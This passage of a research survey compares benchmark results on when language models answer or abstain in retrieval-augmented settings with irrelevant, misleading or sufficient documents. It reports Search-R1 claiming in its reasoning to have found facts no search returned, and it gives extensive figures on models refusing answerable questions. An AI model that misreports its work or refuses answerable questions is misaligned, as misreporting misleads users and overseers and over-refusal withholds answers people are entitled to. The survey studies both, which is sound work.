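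Several differences between the experiments could explain this. GRAB-RAG restricts the model to its context, puts the abstention rule after the passages and question, and requires the model to make a decision before it answers. The experiments also use different models and select questions differently. Neither experiment changes these features one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

Placement had the opposite effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which responded more to the system prompt than to the tool's message. After the explanatory message, they still answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and about 43% incorrectly. By the documents-plus-memory standard, the correct answers are successes. The wrong answers are a problem, although the researchers' string matching probably overcounts them.

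The abstention rule removed few of those errors. Adding it to Opus's system prompt raised abstention on Natural Questions by 21 points, but correct answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong answers fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Opus also lost more correct answers than wrong ones on HotpotQA. The rule depended on the evidence in the search results, not on the model's confidence, so it could suppress a well-remembered fact as easily as a guess.

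Training can leave a model almost unaffected by the tool's message. Search-R1, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, was trained to search with a reward for matching the reference answer. That reward never favoured "unknown", and Search-R1 abstained on fewer than 1% of questions even after the explanation. In 72% of the episodes where it gave a wrong answer after a refusal, it wrote in its reasoning that it had found something no search had returned. In one case, after four failed searches, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

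In the runs above, the researchers decided when the tool should refuse, because they knew which articles were missing. A tool in real use would have to detect missing articles itself, and would sometimes make mistakes.

### The same instruction with fictional facts

Questions about invented facts avoid the disagreement over memory, because models can't have learned the answers in training. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 Japanese questions about fictional companies, products and people, with documents that answer them. They then made a second version of each question by removing every relevant document, so abstention is correct by either standard. The remaining documents were related to the question, for example by sharing its keywords, but gave no evidence for an answer.

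All 15 models were instructed to answer from the context and to say when it lacked the evidence. Their abstention scores ranged from 60% to 95% in Japanese and from 82% to 97% in an English translation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest in both languages. Of the 60 questions behind these scores, 54 had no relevant documents and six had contradictory or cut-off documents.

Llama 3.1 8B did much worse here than in Fasolino's control runs or GRAB-RAG. It scored 83% in English and 60% in Japanese. In Japanese it failed 24 of the 60 questions, and because all but six of the 60 had no relevant documents, at least 18 of the failures were on questions with none. A clear instruction to abstain therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain, even if it obeys a similar instruction perfectly in other tests.

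Itai and colleagues conclude that prompt design is important for guiding abstention. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it, because they compared models and languages and never varied the instruction. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4, the most reliable at abstaining, wrongly abstained on about 26% of the questions for which the context contained the evidence.

### Judging the evidence or obeying a rule

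A model may abstain because it judged its passages insufficient, or because the prompt made refusal more likely whatever the passages contained. The experiments suggest that models do distinguish useful passages from useless ones, but that the instruction strongly affects how they act on the difference.

Changing the passages while keeping the prompt fixed tests whether the instruction makes models refuse regardless of what they retrieve. With GRAB-RAG's abstention prompt, the models answered 79% of questions on average when every passage was gold, but at most 1% when every passage was noise, so a general tendency to refuse can't explain the gap.

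The gap can be much smaller in weaker models. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (Maniyar, Singh and Reddy, 2026) tested Llama 3.2 1B on 150 questions about Australian law, pairing each question once with the right context and once with a random context from an unrelated document. When instructed to refuse if the context was insufficient, the model refused 87% of questions with the wrong context but also 53% with the right one.

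Without that instruction, the model answered nearly every question when given the right context, so it had been able to use the text all along. When given the wrong context, it sometimes responded that the details were missing and sometimes invented an answer. The instruction had made the model refuse more reliably when the context was wrong, but it had also made the model refuse about half the questions it could have answered.

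The reverse check keeps the evidence fixed and changes the instruction. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, did this with images instead of retrieved text. They asked three models 900 questions that the accompanying images couldn't answer, and compared three instructions:

- An instruction to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points.
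- A general instruction to refuse requests that "should not be answered" raised them by 18 to 41 points, although it never mentioned evidence.
- An instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones changed them by between −2 and +13 points.

The safety instruction had only a weak effect, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increases in refusals. But the general instruction worked about as well as the one about evidence, so a rise in refusals doesn't show that a model has become better at noticing missing evidence. About a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, though, and a model might reasonably think that those "should not be answered" for reasons other than missing evidence.

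Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it also changed refusals, lowering them by about eight points in two models and raising them by 15 in the third. The image and the question were the same in both cases, so the evidence can't have caused the change.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' judgements of whether a passage applied to a question with the answers they gave. The passages were true but about the wrong year, place or entity, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015. When asked directly, the models recognized that the passage didn't apply in only 62% of cases. In the main test, the prompt gave no rule for using the context and included "insufficient information" as an option. The models still chose the passage's answer for 20.3% of the questions where they recognized the mismatch when asked directly.

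Instructing the models to use only applicable passages and otherwise abstain roughly halved these wrong choices, mainly because the models abstained more often. The instruction also reduced accuracy when a correct passage was present. The models therefore made some errors because they failed to recognise that a passage was inapplicable, and others because they recognised this but did not act on it.

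A similar gap appears between a model's responses and its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using questions with altered facts, which the models couldn't answer from memory. Under prompts that asked for a refusal when evidence was missing, OLMo 3.1 32B responded correctly to 97% of contexts without a gold passage, but to only 41% of contexts that supported a single answer. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations under a plain prompt identified 93% of the first kind and 86% of the second. Many smaller models made the opposite error and answered everything despite the instruction. Because the classifier was trained on labelled examples, its success shows that the activations contain information about the evidence, but not that the model uses it when deciding whether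 to answer.

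## When every document is noise: the effect of the kind of noise

Even under a fixed prompt, a model may ignore one useless passage and take a wrong answer from another. Much depends on how closely the passage resembles an answer. One of Setiawan's example questions is "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?", and the correct answer is Tami Lynn. A search might return four kinds of noise:

- random text, such as a paragraph about Norwegian glaciers
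- an on-topic passage, such as a history of soul music
- a passage that names the right entities, such as an account of the song's chart success that never mentions the singer
- a passage that states a wrong answer, such as a biography that gives the singer's name as Anne Archer

Models answer least often from the first kind of noise and most often from the last, but the rates vary widely between experiments.

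### Measuring a passage's power to mislead

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give a model a question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The passage's *distracting effect* is the probability that the model does anything else:

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

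A score near 0 means the model will almost certainly abstain, and a score near 1 means it will almost certainly answer. A model that answers from memory despite the instruction also scores near 1, whatever the passage contains. The researchers therefore use the score only to rank passages for the same question, since answering from memory should affect all of their scores about equally.

One study used a language model to write several kinds of misleading passage. Of these generated passages, those that only discussed a related topic distracted models least, while those that suggested a wrong answer with a disclaimer, such as "may have been", distracted them most on average.

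One example asks which film features the song "On the Road Again" (the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*). A passage about the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 for two models with 3 billion parameters, although the passage calls the belief incorrect. A passage about other Willie Nelson songs in other films scored at most 0.34 across seven models. Both passages name the singer and some films, but only the first connects a film to the song in the question.

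Search systems tend to rank distracting passages highly. The highest-ranked irrelevant passages were the most distracting, and adding a reranker (a second model that reorders the results) made the top few more distracting. Amiraz and colleagues also tried searching with the question's vector minus the answer's vector, which favours passages close to the question but far from its answer. These passages were less distracting than ordinary search results, so similarity to the question isn't the only thing that makes a passage distracting.

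Some of the search results treated as irrelevant may have been useful. The researchers removed passages that contained the answer string or that an entailment model judged to support the answer, but entailment models miss some indirect support.

The most distracting passages were largely the same for all seven models, but how distracting a passage was varied more from model to model. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, for example, scored only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B.

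Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Magic Mushroom*, mixed noise with gold passages and found a similar order. Passages with altered key facts reduced accuracy the most, and passages from unrelated questions reduced it the least. The researchers also traced one question about Greek mythology through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's attention, a set of weights that control how much each part of the text influences later processing, increasingly concentrated on the passage with the wrong fact rather than the unrelated one. This is only one case, and attention weights are an imperfect guide to what causes an answer.

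### Random text and the claim that it helps

Random text contains little that a model could mistake for an answer. Given off-topic passages and an instruction to abstain, the model Fasolino tested always abstained, and the much smaller model Maniyar and colleagues tested usually did.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu et al., 2024) claims that adding random passages can even improve accuracy, in some settings by up to about 35%. It suggests that the extra text keeps the model's attention from becoming too concentrated.

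Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) began *The Powerless Noise* by reproducing the result with the original settings. Llama 2 7B answered 56.5% of questions correctly with only a gold passage, 48.8% with one random passage added before it, and 58.7% with 14 added. A single on-topic passage without the answer cut accuracy to 42.8%.

However, the original settings made the gold-only condition unusually hard. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, the software cut off every response after 15 tokens, and the models received raw text without the chat format used in their training. Under these settings, Llama 3 8B scored 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. The low score came mostly from malformed output, with 73.6% of the responses containing placeholder text such as a blank line to fill in.

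Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, raised the limit to 100 tokens, and removed both the five-token rule and the option to refuse. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the gold passage alone and 85.1% with 14 random passages. Adding random text didn't meaningfully improve any of the five models they tested, and it made most of them slightly worse. With a different prompt that allowed the response "Unsure about answer", random text raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 76.1% to 78.4%, but the other four models didn't show a similar gain.

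This is strong evidence against a general benefit, but it leaves part of the dispute open. Some of the largest gains came from adding random passages to ordinary search results. With four search results, for example, adding 15 random passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 20.6% to 29.5%. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced those gains under the old settings but tested the improved prompts only with a gold passage present. Neither side ran controlled tests on all-noise contexts, so we can't tell from their results whether random text affects abstention when nothing else in the context helps.

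Cuconasu also worked on *The Distracting Effect*, which describes the 2024 result more modestly, as showing that random passages don't degrade answers.

### Passages that name the right entities

On-topic passages are harder to dismiss, although the models tested on GRAB-RAG, Setiawan's benchmark, almost never answered from hard negatives under the abstention prompt. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* reports a very different result from tests of 12 models, each given 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient contexts and told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer.

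| Model | Answered with insufficient context | Refused with sufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 81.7% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.0% | 7.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 68.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
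| Qwen3 14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 40.0% | 18.3% |

On average, the models answered 64% of questions with insufficient contexts and 86% with sufficient ones. Missing evidence reduced how often they answered, but far less than it did for GRAB-RAG's models.

Differences between the passages probably explain part of the gap. GRAB-RAG's all-noise contexts contain no gold passages, but many of the insufficient contexts here keep most of the evidence. For HotpotQA questions, only one supporting passage was replaced. In one example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the remaining passages state that Bong Joon-ho directed the film and that it won an award in 2019. A careless reader might answer "2019". A model might also remember the correct year, 1969, and the test would count that answer as a failure too.

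Other contexts are just as misleading. For SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators wrote questions about a paragraph that can't be answered from it. The paragraph often contains a name or date of the same type as the expected answer.

The effect of the dataset is harder to judge because the table pools the 300 insufficient contexts, which come equally from six datasets. One of these, HotpotQA, appears in both experiments. GRAB-RAG's models answered at most 0.9% of HotpotQA questions when every document was noise, so the questions alone don't lead models to answer.

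Model weakness isn't the main explanation. Phi-4 answered 40% of the insufficient cases, while the smaller Phi-4-mini answered at most 1% of GRAB-RAG's questions. Size has no consistent effect within the Qwen3 family either. The exception is SmolLM2, which answered almost everything and probably couldn't follow the instruction.

The passages can't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3 8B and 32B also answered most questions in Chandradevan and colleagues' search experiment, where every document was noise. GRAB-RAG's stricter prompt and response format may explain some of the rest.

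Llama 3.1 8B behaved very differently in two studies that gave it only noise documents. Under GRAB-RAG's abstention prompt, it answered none of the questions from Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues gave it questions from the same dataset, with ten noise passages and an instruction to decline if it lacked the information to be certain, and it declined only 5.9% of them. Qwen2.5 7B also answered none of the Natural Questions questions in GRAB-RAG, but declined 45.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

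The noise differed, as did the prompts and the selection of questions. Zhang and colleagues prepared 31 noise passages for each question, ten of which had altered key facts. If they drew the ten passages for each context at random from these 31, more than 99% of the contexts included at least one passage with altered facts.

### A fluent wrong answer

GRAB-RAG's misleading contexts test the effect of a wrong answer directly. To build each one, Setiawan replaced the answer in a gold passage with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. A program confirmed that the correct answer no longer appeared. Setiawan then shuffled the edited passage with four hard negatives.

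With the abstention prompt, the models answered 0.3% of questions on average when given five hard negatives, and 41.6% when the edited passage replaced one of them. The table shows the answer rates for the misleading contexts under the same three prompts.

| Model and dataset | Basic | Abstention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 81.7% | 43.1% | 25.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 30.9% | 13.6% | 6.7% |
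| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 82.7% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 47.0% | 27.9% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 79.2% | 71.3% | 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 27.9% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Average | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |

Under the abstention prompt, 63% of the answers repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about whether the documents were sufficient helped Phi but hardly changed the results for the other two.

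The models answered far more often on Natural Questions than on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name in a multi-hop question often breaks the chain of facts, which a model may notice. A simpler explanation is that the misleading context contains only one of the two gold passages for each HotpotQA question, in edited form. A model that needs both passages has a good reason to abstain, whether or not it notices the error. The average for Natural Questions alone, about 63%, is therefore a better estimate of how often these models answer when a wrong answer looks fully supported.

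A sufficiency check can't reliably catch such an error, because a false passage, like the outdated page about food allergens, can make a context sufficient. A model that checks for sufficiency and then answers "Anne Archer" has followed the prompt.

A model could detect the error only through outside knowledge, a contradicting passage, or a flaw in the text. These models rarely had the knowledge, since they answered only 12.0% of the questions correctly without documents. The hard negatives didn't contain the correct answer either. In a sample of 200 edited passages, Setiawan found that 13% had clumsy replacements that might reveal the edit, while the rest were fluent or borderline. To abstain on all the fluent ones, a model would probably have to distrust many true passages too. GRAB-RAG shows that an instruction to abstain doesn't protect against false documents, but it doesn't show that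 the models read carelessly.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) treats missing evidence and misleading evidence as separate problems, because missing evidence calls for another search, while misleading documents need to be removed. Its misleading contexts always include at least one good passage. For example, a context might contain both "Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" and the same claim about Taipei 101. A system might detect that conflict from the documents alone, without knowing the answer.

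### Defects that a careful reader can find

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on this kind of visible defect. Some contexts give two conflicting figures for the same company's revenue. Others omit a necessary fact, leave a term ambiguous or contradict an assumption in the question. In the remaining two types, the question requires more detail than the context provides, or an opinion when the context contains only facts.

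The researchers started with questions that leading models could answer from the original passages. Language models then introduced the defects, and the researchers kept only the versions that every checking model approved. The tested models had to either answer or give a refusal code naming the defect.

Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single passages, refusing correctly in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model on this task, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably improved the scores.

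In these percentages, a refusal with the wrong code also counts as a failure, so the models didn't necessarily answer all the other questions. With single passages, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it identified the right defect only 54.1% of the time.

GPT-4o was also too cautious, refusing more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. But the contexts for those questions also had mild defects, which Muhamed and colleagues expected a competent model to resolve, so the figure is a poor guide to how often GPT-4o would refuse with clean passages.

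### When the whole corpus is poor

The kind of noise also depends on the collection being searched. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. These ask about unknown facts, leave out necessary details or rest on false assumptions, as in "How many eggs do tigers lay?" No document can correctly answer these questions as asked, but some can show what is wrong with them.

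*Over-searching* means continuing to search when more results no longer improve the response. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but reduced abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When OpenAI's o4-mini could search more times, its abstention rate kept falling, while its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches.

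They then compared four sources, using six of the models:

| Source | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% |
| C5, a noisy collection without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% |

Xie and colleagues suggest that consistently poor results may help models identify questions that have no answer. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' rankings, in which better search systems returned more distracting noise. Live web search also produced the most correct answers and the fewest abstentions. But C5 only matched current Wikipedia, the most reliable of the four sources, so a poor corpus isn't necessary for better abstention. The models also used about 3.6 times as much computation per correct response with C5 as with current Wikipedia.

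Whether the models abstained depended more on what the retrieved documents implied about the question. The researchers used a language model to label documents as positive if they seemed to support an answer, and negative if they suggested that there was none. The models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when a search returned only positive documents, and on 89–99% when it returned only negative ones.

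Some of this difference may come from the questions, because a well-known false assumption is easier to recognize and more likely to have a document that corrects it. Xie and colleagues also added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, which raised abstention by only 3.6 percentage points. They suspect that the search rarely returned the new documents because they ranked too low, and that the many positive documents outweighed those it did return.

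## When every document is relevant: remaining refusals and overly strict judgements

When every document supports the answer, the model should answer under both standards. Models usually do, but they sometimes refuse, and the prompt again has a large effect on how often.

Distractors can't explain refusals when every retrieved document is relevant. *GRACE* (2026), which describes a way to train models to answer or abstain according to their evidence, notes that the task is much easier when the context contains only gold passages. A model that refuses under these conditions would probably refuse at least as often with ordinary search results.

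### Five gold passages under three prompts

In one GRAB-RAG condition, all five passages are gold. Setiawan gave the three small models 1,000 questions here, using the same three prompts as with noise. On average, the models answered 91.7% of the questions with the basic prompt, 79.3% with the abstention prompt and 78.5% with the reasoning prompt.

Each question from Natural Questions has one gold passage and each question from HotpotQA has two, so Setiawan repeated these passages to fill all five slots. The models therefore saw the same evidence several times, not five independent sources that agreed.

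The number of gold copies made little difference to how often the models answered. When Setiawan replaced two of the five passages with hard negatives, the average answer rate with the abstention prompt fell only from 79.3% to 79.0%. But the models abstained on 8.7% of the questions they had answered correctly with five gold slots, and gained about as many answers on other questions. Many questions must have been borderline, so that a small change in the context could tip a model from answering to refusing.

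The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model and dataset | Basic | Abstention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 89.0% | 56.2% | 51.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 85.4% | 63.0% | 60.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 94.4% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 97.2% | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 92.0% | 90.8% | 87.6% |
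| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 92.2% | 87.0% | 86.0% |

Phi-4-mini accounts for about three quarters of the drop between the basic and abstention prompts. Llama and Qwen lost about five percentage points on average. Phi and Qwen answered slightly less often with the reasoning prompt than with the abstention prompt, but Llama answered more often.

In 378 cases, a model answered with the basic prompt but refused with the abstention prompt. The lost answer was correct in 173 of these cases (45.8%). For example, one model had answered "Jordan Fisher" when asked who was playing at halftime at the Pro Bowl. The other 205 answers didn't exactly match the key. Of these, 71 had no words in common with it, such as "Tom Kane" instead of "Frank Oz" for the actor who plays Yoda in *Revenge of the Sith*. The remaining 134 shared at least one word with the key, and a more lenient scorer would probably accept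 some of them. Between 46% and 81% of the lost answers were therefore good.

For Llama and Qwen, the abstention rule prevented more answers when the passages were gold than when they were useless, since these two models rarely answered from useless passages even without the rule. The rule also helped by reducing the number of answers they gave when a passage supported a wrong answer.

GRAB-RAG's measure of needless abstention doesn't capture this drawback. It counts refusals only among questions that a model answers correctly with five gold slots and the abstention prompt, so the rate in that condition is 0% by definition.

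### Refusals in tests with mixed documents

Other tests give models enough evidence to answer but mix it with irrelevant text. They show how often models refuse questions they could answer, but not how often this happens when every document is relevant.

The 12 models in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* refused up to 29.7% of the cases with sufficient evidence. Qwen3 0.6B had the highest rate but refused only 46.3% of the cases with insufficient evidence, so it was poor at telling the two apart.

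LIT-RAGBench, the test with fictional companies and products, has 54 answerable questions in each language. Each comes with up to three relevant documents and enough irrelevant ones to make at least eight. The table shows the share of these questions that each model refused. The last column shows its score on the 60 questions that models should decline to answer, averaged over both languages.

| Model | Refused, Japanese | Refused, English | Abstention score |
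|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.4% | 22.2% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.3% | 22.2% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7% | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 13.0% | 11.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 5.6% | 11.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.4% | 7.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 9.3% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.4% | 5.6% | 82.5% |
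| GPT-5 nano | 7.4% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| o3 | 1.9% | 7.4% | 82.5% |
| o4-mini | 1.9% | 7.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 9.3% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.7% | 1.9% | 82.5% |

Itai and colleagues see a trade-off between abstaining when a question can't be answered and answering when it can, since Claude Sonnet 4 was the best at abstaining and also refused the most answerable questions. But the trade-off is loose. GPT-5 came within about four points of Claude's abstention score while refusing only a quarter as many answerable questions, and Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both. A single question changes a score by almost two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

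Claude refused 8 of the 54 questions in Japanese and 20 in English, although the English set is a translation of the Japanese one. Unless the translation damaged the evidence, something other than the facts in the documents must have made Claude refuse more often in English. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, refusing 9 questions in Japanese and 4 in English.

In one part of *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), open models answered 106 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats or which disease rules out its use. Each question came with text from Wikipedia and medical abstracts that named the correct disease, and the options included "Not enough information to tell". Five models chose that option for 7.5% to 29.2% of the questions.

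The larger Qwen2.5 models were more cautious. The 0.5B model declined 9 questions, the 7B model 26 and the 14B model 31. The 7B model gave six fewer correct answers than the 0.5B model, but also 11 fewer wrong ones. The 14B model gave four fewer correct answers than the 7B model and only one fewer wrong answer.

### Why a judge can be stricter than an answering model

Some systems use a separate model to judge whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient. In *S2G-RAG*, this judge is a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B that reads the evidence collected so far and decides whether the system should search again. Its reported error rates on HotpotQA are 31.60% for sufficient contexts and 6.44% for insufficient ones, but both figures may understate the true rates because the chart's caption describes them as percentages of all the cases tested. If the caption is right, the judge wrongly judged more than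 31.60% of the sufficient contexts to be insufficient.

The judge is strict partly because of the instructions used to produce its training labels. A larger model, GPT-4o mini, produced the labels and was told to ignore its own knowledge and accept a context only if it contained "enough explicit evidence". Muhamed and colleagues also restricted their answering models to the context, but their prompt called for "common-sense inference and basic mathematics". If the documents state only that Utzon was born in Copenhagen, a judge following the first instruction could reject them as evidence of his country of birth, while a model following the second would probably answer "Denmark".

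Joren and colleagues tested a judge that had to decide whether a context was sufficient "to infer" the answer, and it missed only about 6% of the sufficient contexts. This more permissive wording may have helped, but the judge was also a much larger model and was tested on different questions.

Imbalanced training data is a less likely explanation for the strictness of *S2G-RAG*'s judge, because 1,396 of the judge's 2,804 training examples were labeled "sufficient".

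The consequences of a mistake also differ. If this judge wrongly rejects a context, the system spends time on another search, but if it wrongly accepts one, the search ends and the system may give a wrong answer. It therefore makes sense to tolerate many unnecessary searches to avoid a few premature answers. A model that answers users directly can't fall back on another search, so each unnecessary refusal leaves someone without an answer.

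In *S2G-RAG*, the answering model responds after four rounds of searching even if the judge still rejects the evidence. When asked for the historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York, the system named the wrong district, although the judge had rightly rejected the evidence in every round. The judge's 31.60% figure therefore isn't an over-refusal rate, though it could become one if a developer made the system abstain after every rejection.

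Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be correct. The researchers counted a context as sufficient if the search had found every gold document, but the judge read only the sentences that another model had selected from those documents. If that model left out a necessary sentence, the judge was right to call the selected sentences insufficient.

### Wrong answers despite sufficient evidence

When a context is sufficient, a wrong answer can be a bigger problem than a refusal. Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on the roughly 63 contexts they had labelled sufficient by hand.

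| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% |

Four of the five models answered wrongly more often than they abstained, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained seven times and answered wrongly twice. Its overall accuracy was almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the two models differed mainly in whether they abstained or answered wrongly when they failed. All five models are now old, and the numbers are too small to separate the top three by accuracy.

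The weaker models had more trouble with longer contexts. On larger question sets labelled by the automatic judge, Gemma answered 64.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly when the context was sufficient, but only 27.5% of FreshQA questions and 23.3% of MuSiQue questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.5%, 89.1% and 83.4% on the same three datasets. Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result on HotpotQA to its shorter contexts.

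Smaller models failed both by abstaining and by answering wrongly. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B answered 19.6% of all questions correctly, abstained on 53.6% and got 26.8% wrong. The judge had labelled 44.6% of the MuSiQue contexts sufficient, so even if all of Llama's correct answers came from those contexts, it failed on more than half of them. Mistral 7B abstained on only 11.8% of the questions but answered 59.4% wrongly. Telling Mistral to answer more often would hardly help, since it already answers most questions and gets most of them wrong.

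### Adding more relevant documents

If one calculator manual explains that AC means "all clear", nine more that say the same add no information, but they might make a cautious model less likely to refuse. The available tests suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first good document, at least for simple questions.

Zhou and colleagues gave models ten passages and found that precision (the share of answers that were correct) was not significantly higher when five passages supported the answer than when only one did. Over-refusal was already low with one supporting passage. Given that passage and nine irrelevant ones, Qwen2.5 7B refused no questions and answered 86.3% correctly. Its score for how well it used supporting passages was 0.738 with one such passage and 0.759 when all ten supported the answer.

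With five supporting passages instead of one, the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely on English questions but less closely on Chinese ones.

The total stayed at ten passages, so each added supporting passage replaced an irrelevant one. The lack of a large improvement suggests that neither adding supporting passages nor removing irrelevant ones mattered much for short factual questions that usually need only one document.

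Questions that require several facts are different, because a second relevant document may supply a fact the first one lacks. Accuracy in *S2G-RAG* rose steeply over the first few rounds of searching and then levelled off, presumably once the system had found the necessary facts. As the maximum number of sentences kept from each round rose from two to ten, exact-match accuracy stayed between 43.2% and 43.4%. The model selecting the sentences could keep fewer than the maximum, so the contexts may not have grown by much.

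None of these experiments varies only the number of independent sources that state the answer. GRAB-RAG repeats passages, Zhou and colleagues replace noise with supporting documents, and multi-hop questions spread different facts over different documents. Independent agreement could matter in a way that repetition doesn't, because five unrelated web pages with the same answer give a model more reason to trust it than five copies of one page.

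### Strictness, missed connections and wrong labels

A model can refuse to answer despite supposedly sufficient evidence for three reasons. It may require too much evidence, it may fail to combine the facts it has, or the context may not contain the answer despite its label. A different prompt might fix the first problem, but it won't enable a model to read a broken table, and it won't add a missing fact to a passage.

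Researchers can identify strictness by changing the instruction while keeping the documents fixed. The clearest cases are the 173 correct answers that GRAB-RAG's models gave with the basic prompt but withheld with the abstention prompt, even though the passages contained enough for the models to produce them.

Combining facts doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty in that test. With the abstention prompt, the models answered 78.8% of the questions from Natural Questions, which need one gold passage, and 79.7% of those from HotpotQA, which usually need two.

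In LIT-RAGBench, models sometimes failed even when the documents contained the information they needed. One question asks which of two companies ranked higher in 2024. The documents state that Company Y came first that year, and that Company X came second in 2025 after rising one place. Smaller models found both facts about Company X but couldn't work out that it had been third in 2024. When Itai and colleagues split long tables into pieces and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to extract the right data and often abstained. Repeating the column headings in every piece didn't solve the problem, so the researchers recommend restoring the order of the pieces before giving them to the model.

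The benchmark's category scores allow a rough comparison of two models on the 54 answerable English questions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 20 and answered at most five others wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B refused 12 and answered at least 18 others wrongly. Llama often couldn't work out the answer, whether it refused or responded. Claude's refusals look more like caution, although in some cases it may have correctly judged that it couldn't infer the answer.

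Wrong labels are the easiest cause to overlook. Setiawan checked the gold passages for 200 questions by hand and found that for 4% of the questions, the passages contained the answer string but didn't support the answer. For another 8%, the support was borderline or easy to miss. Wrong labels could therefore explain much of the 8.3% of questions that went unanswered with the basic prompt, but not the additional refusals with the abstention prompt, because the passages were the same for both.

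The answer key can be wrong too. Joren and colleagues examined failures with sufficient context and found some in which the key conflicted with the source, so a model that reads the document correctly is marked wrong. Other failures came from arithmetic or from facts that the model didn't combine, and in many cases the researchers couldn't determine the cause.

In the drug experiment, a text counted as relevant if it named the correct disease, even if it didn't state the relationship that the question asked about. For example, a text might mention heart failure as a side effect of a drug without stating that patients with heart failure shouldn't take the drug. The models declined 7.5% to 29.2% of questions, and may therefore have been right to decline some of them.

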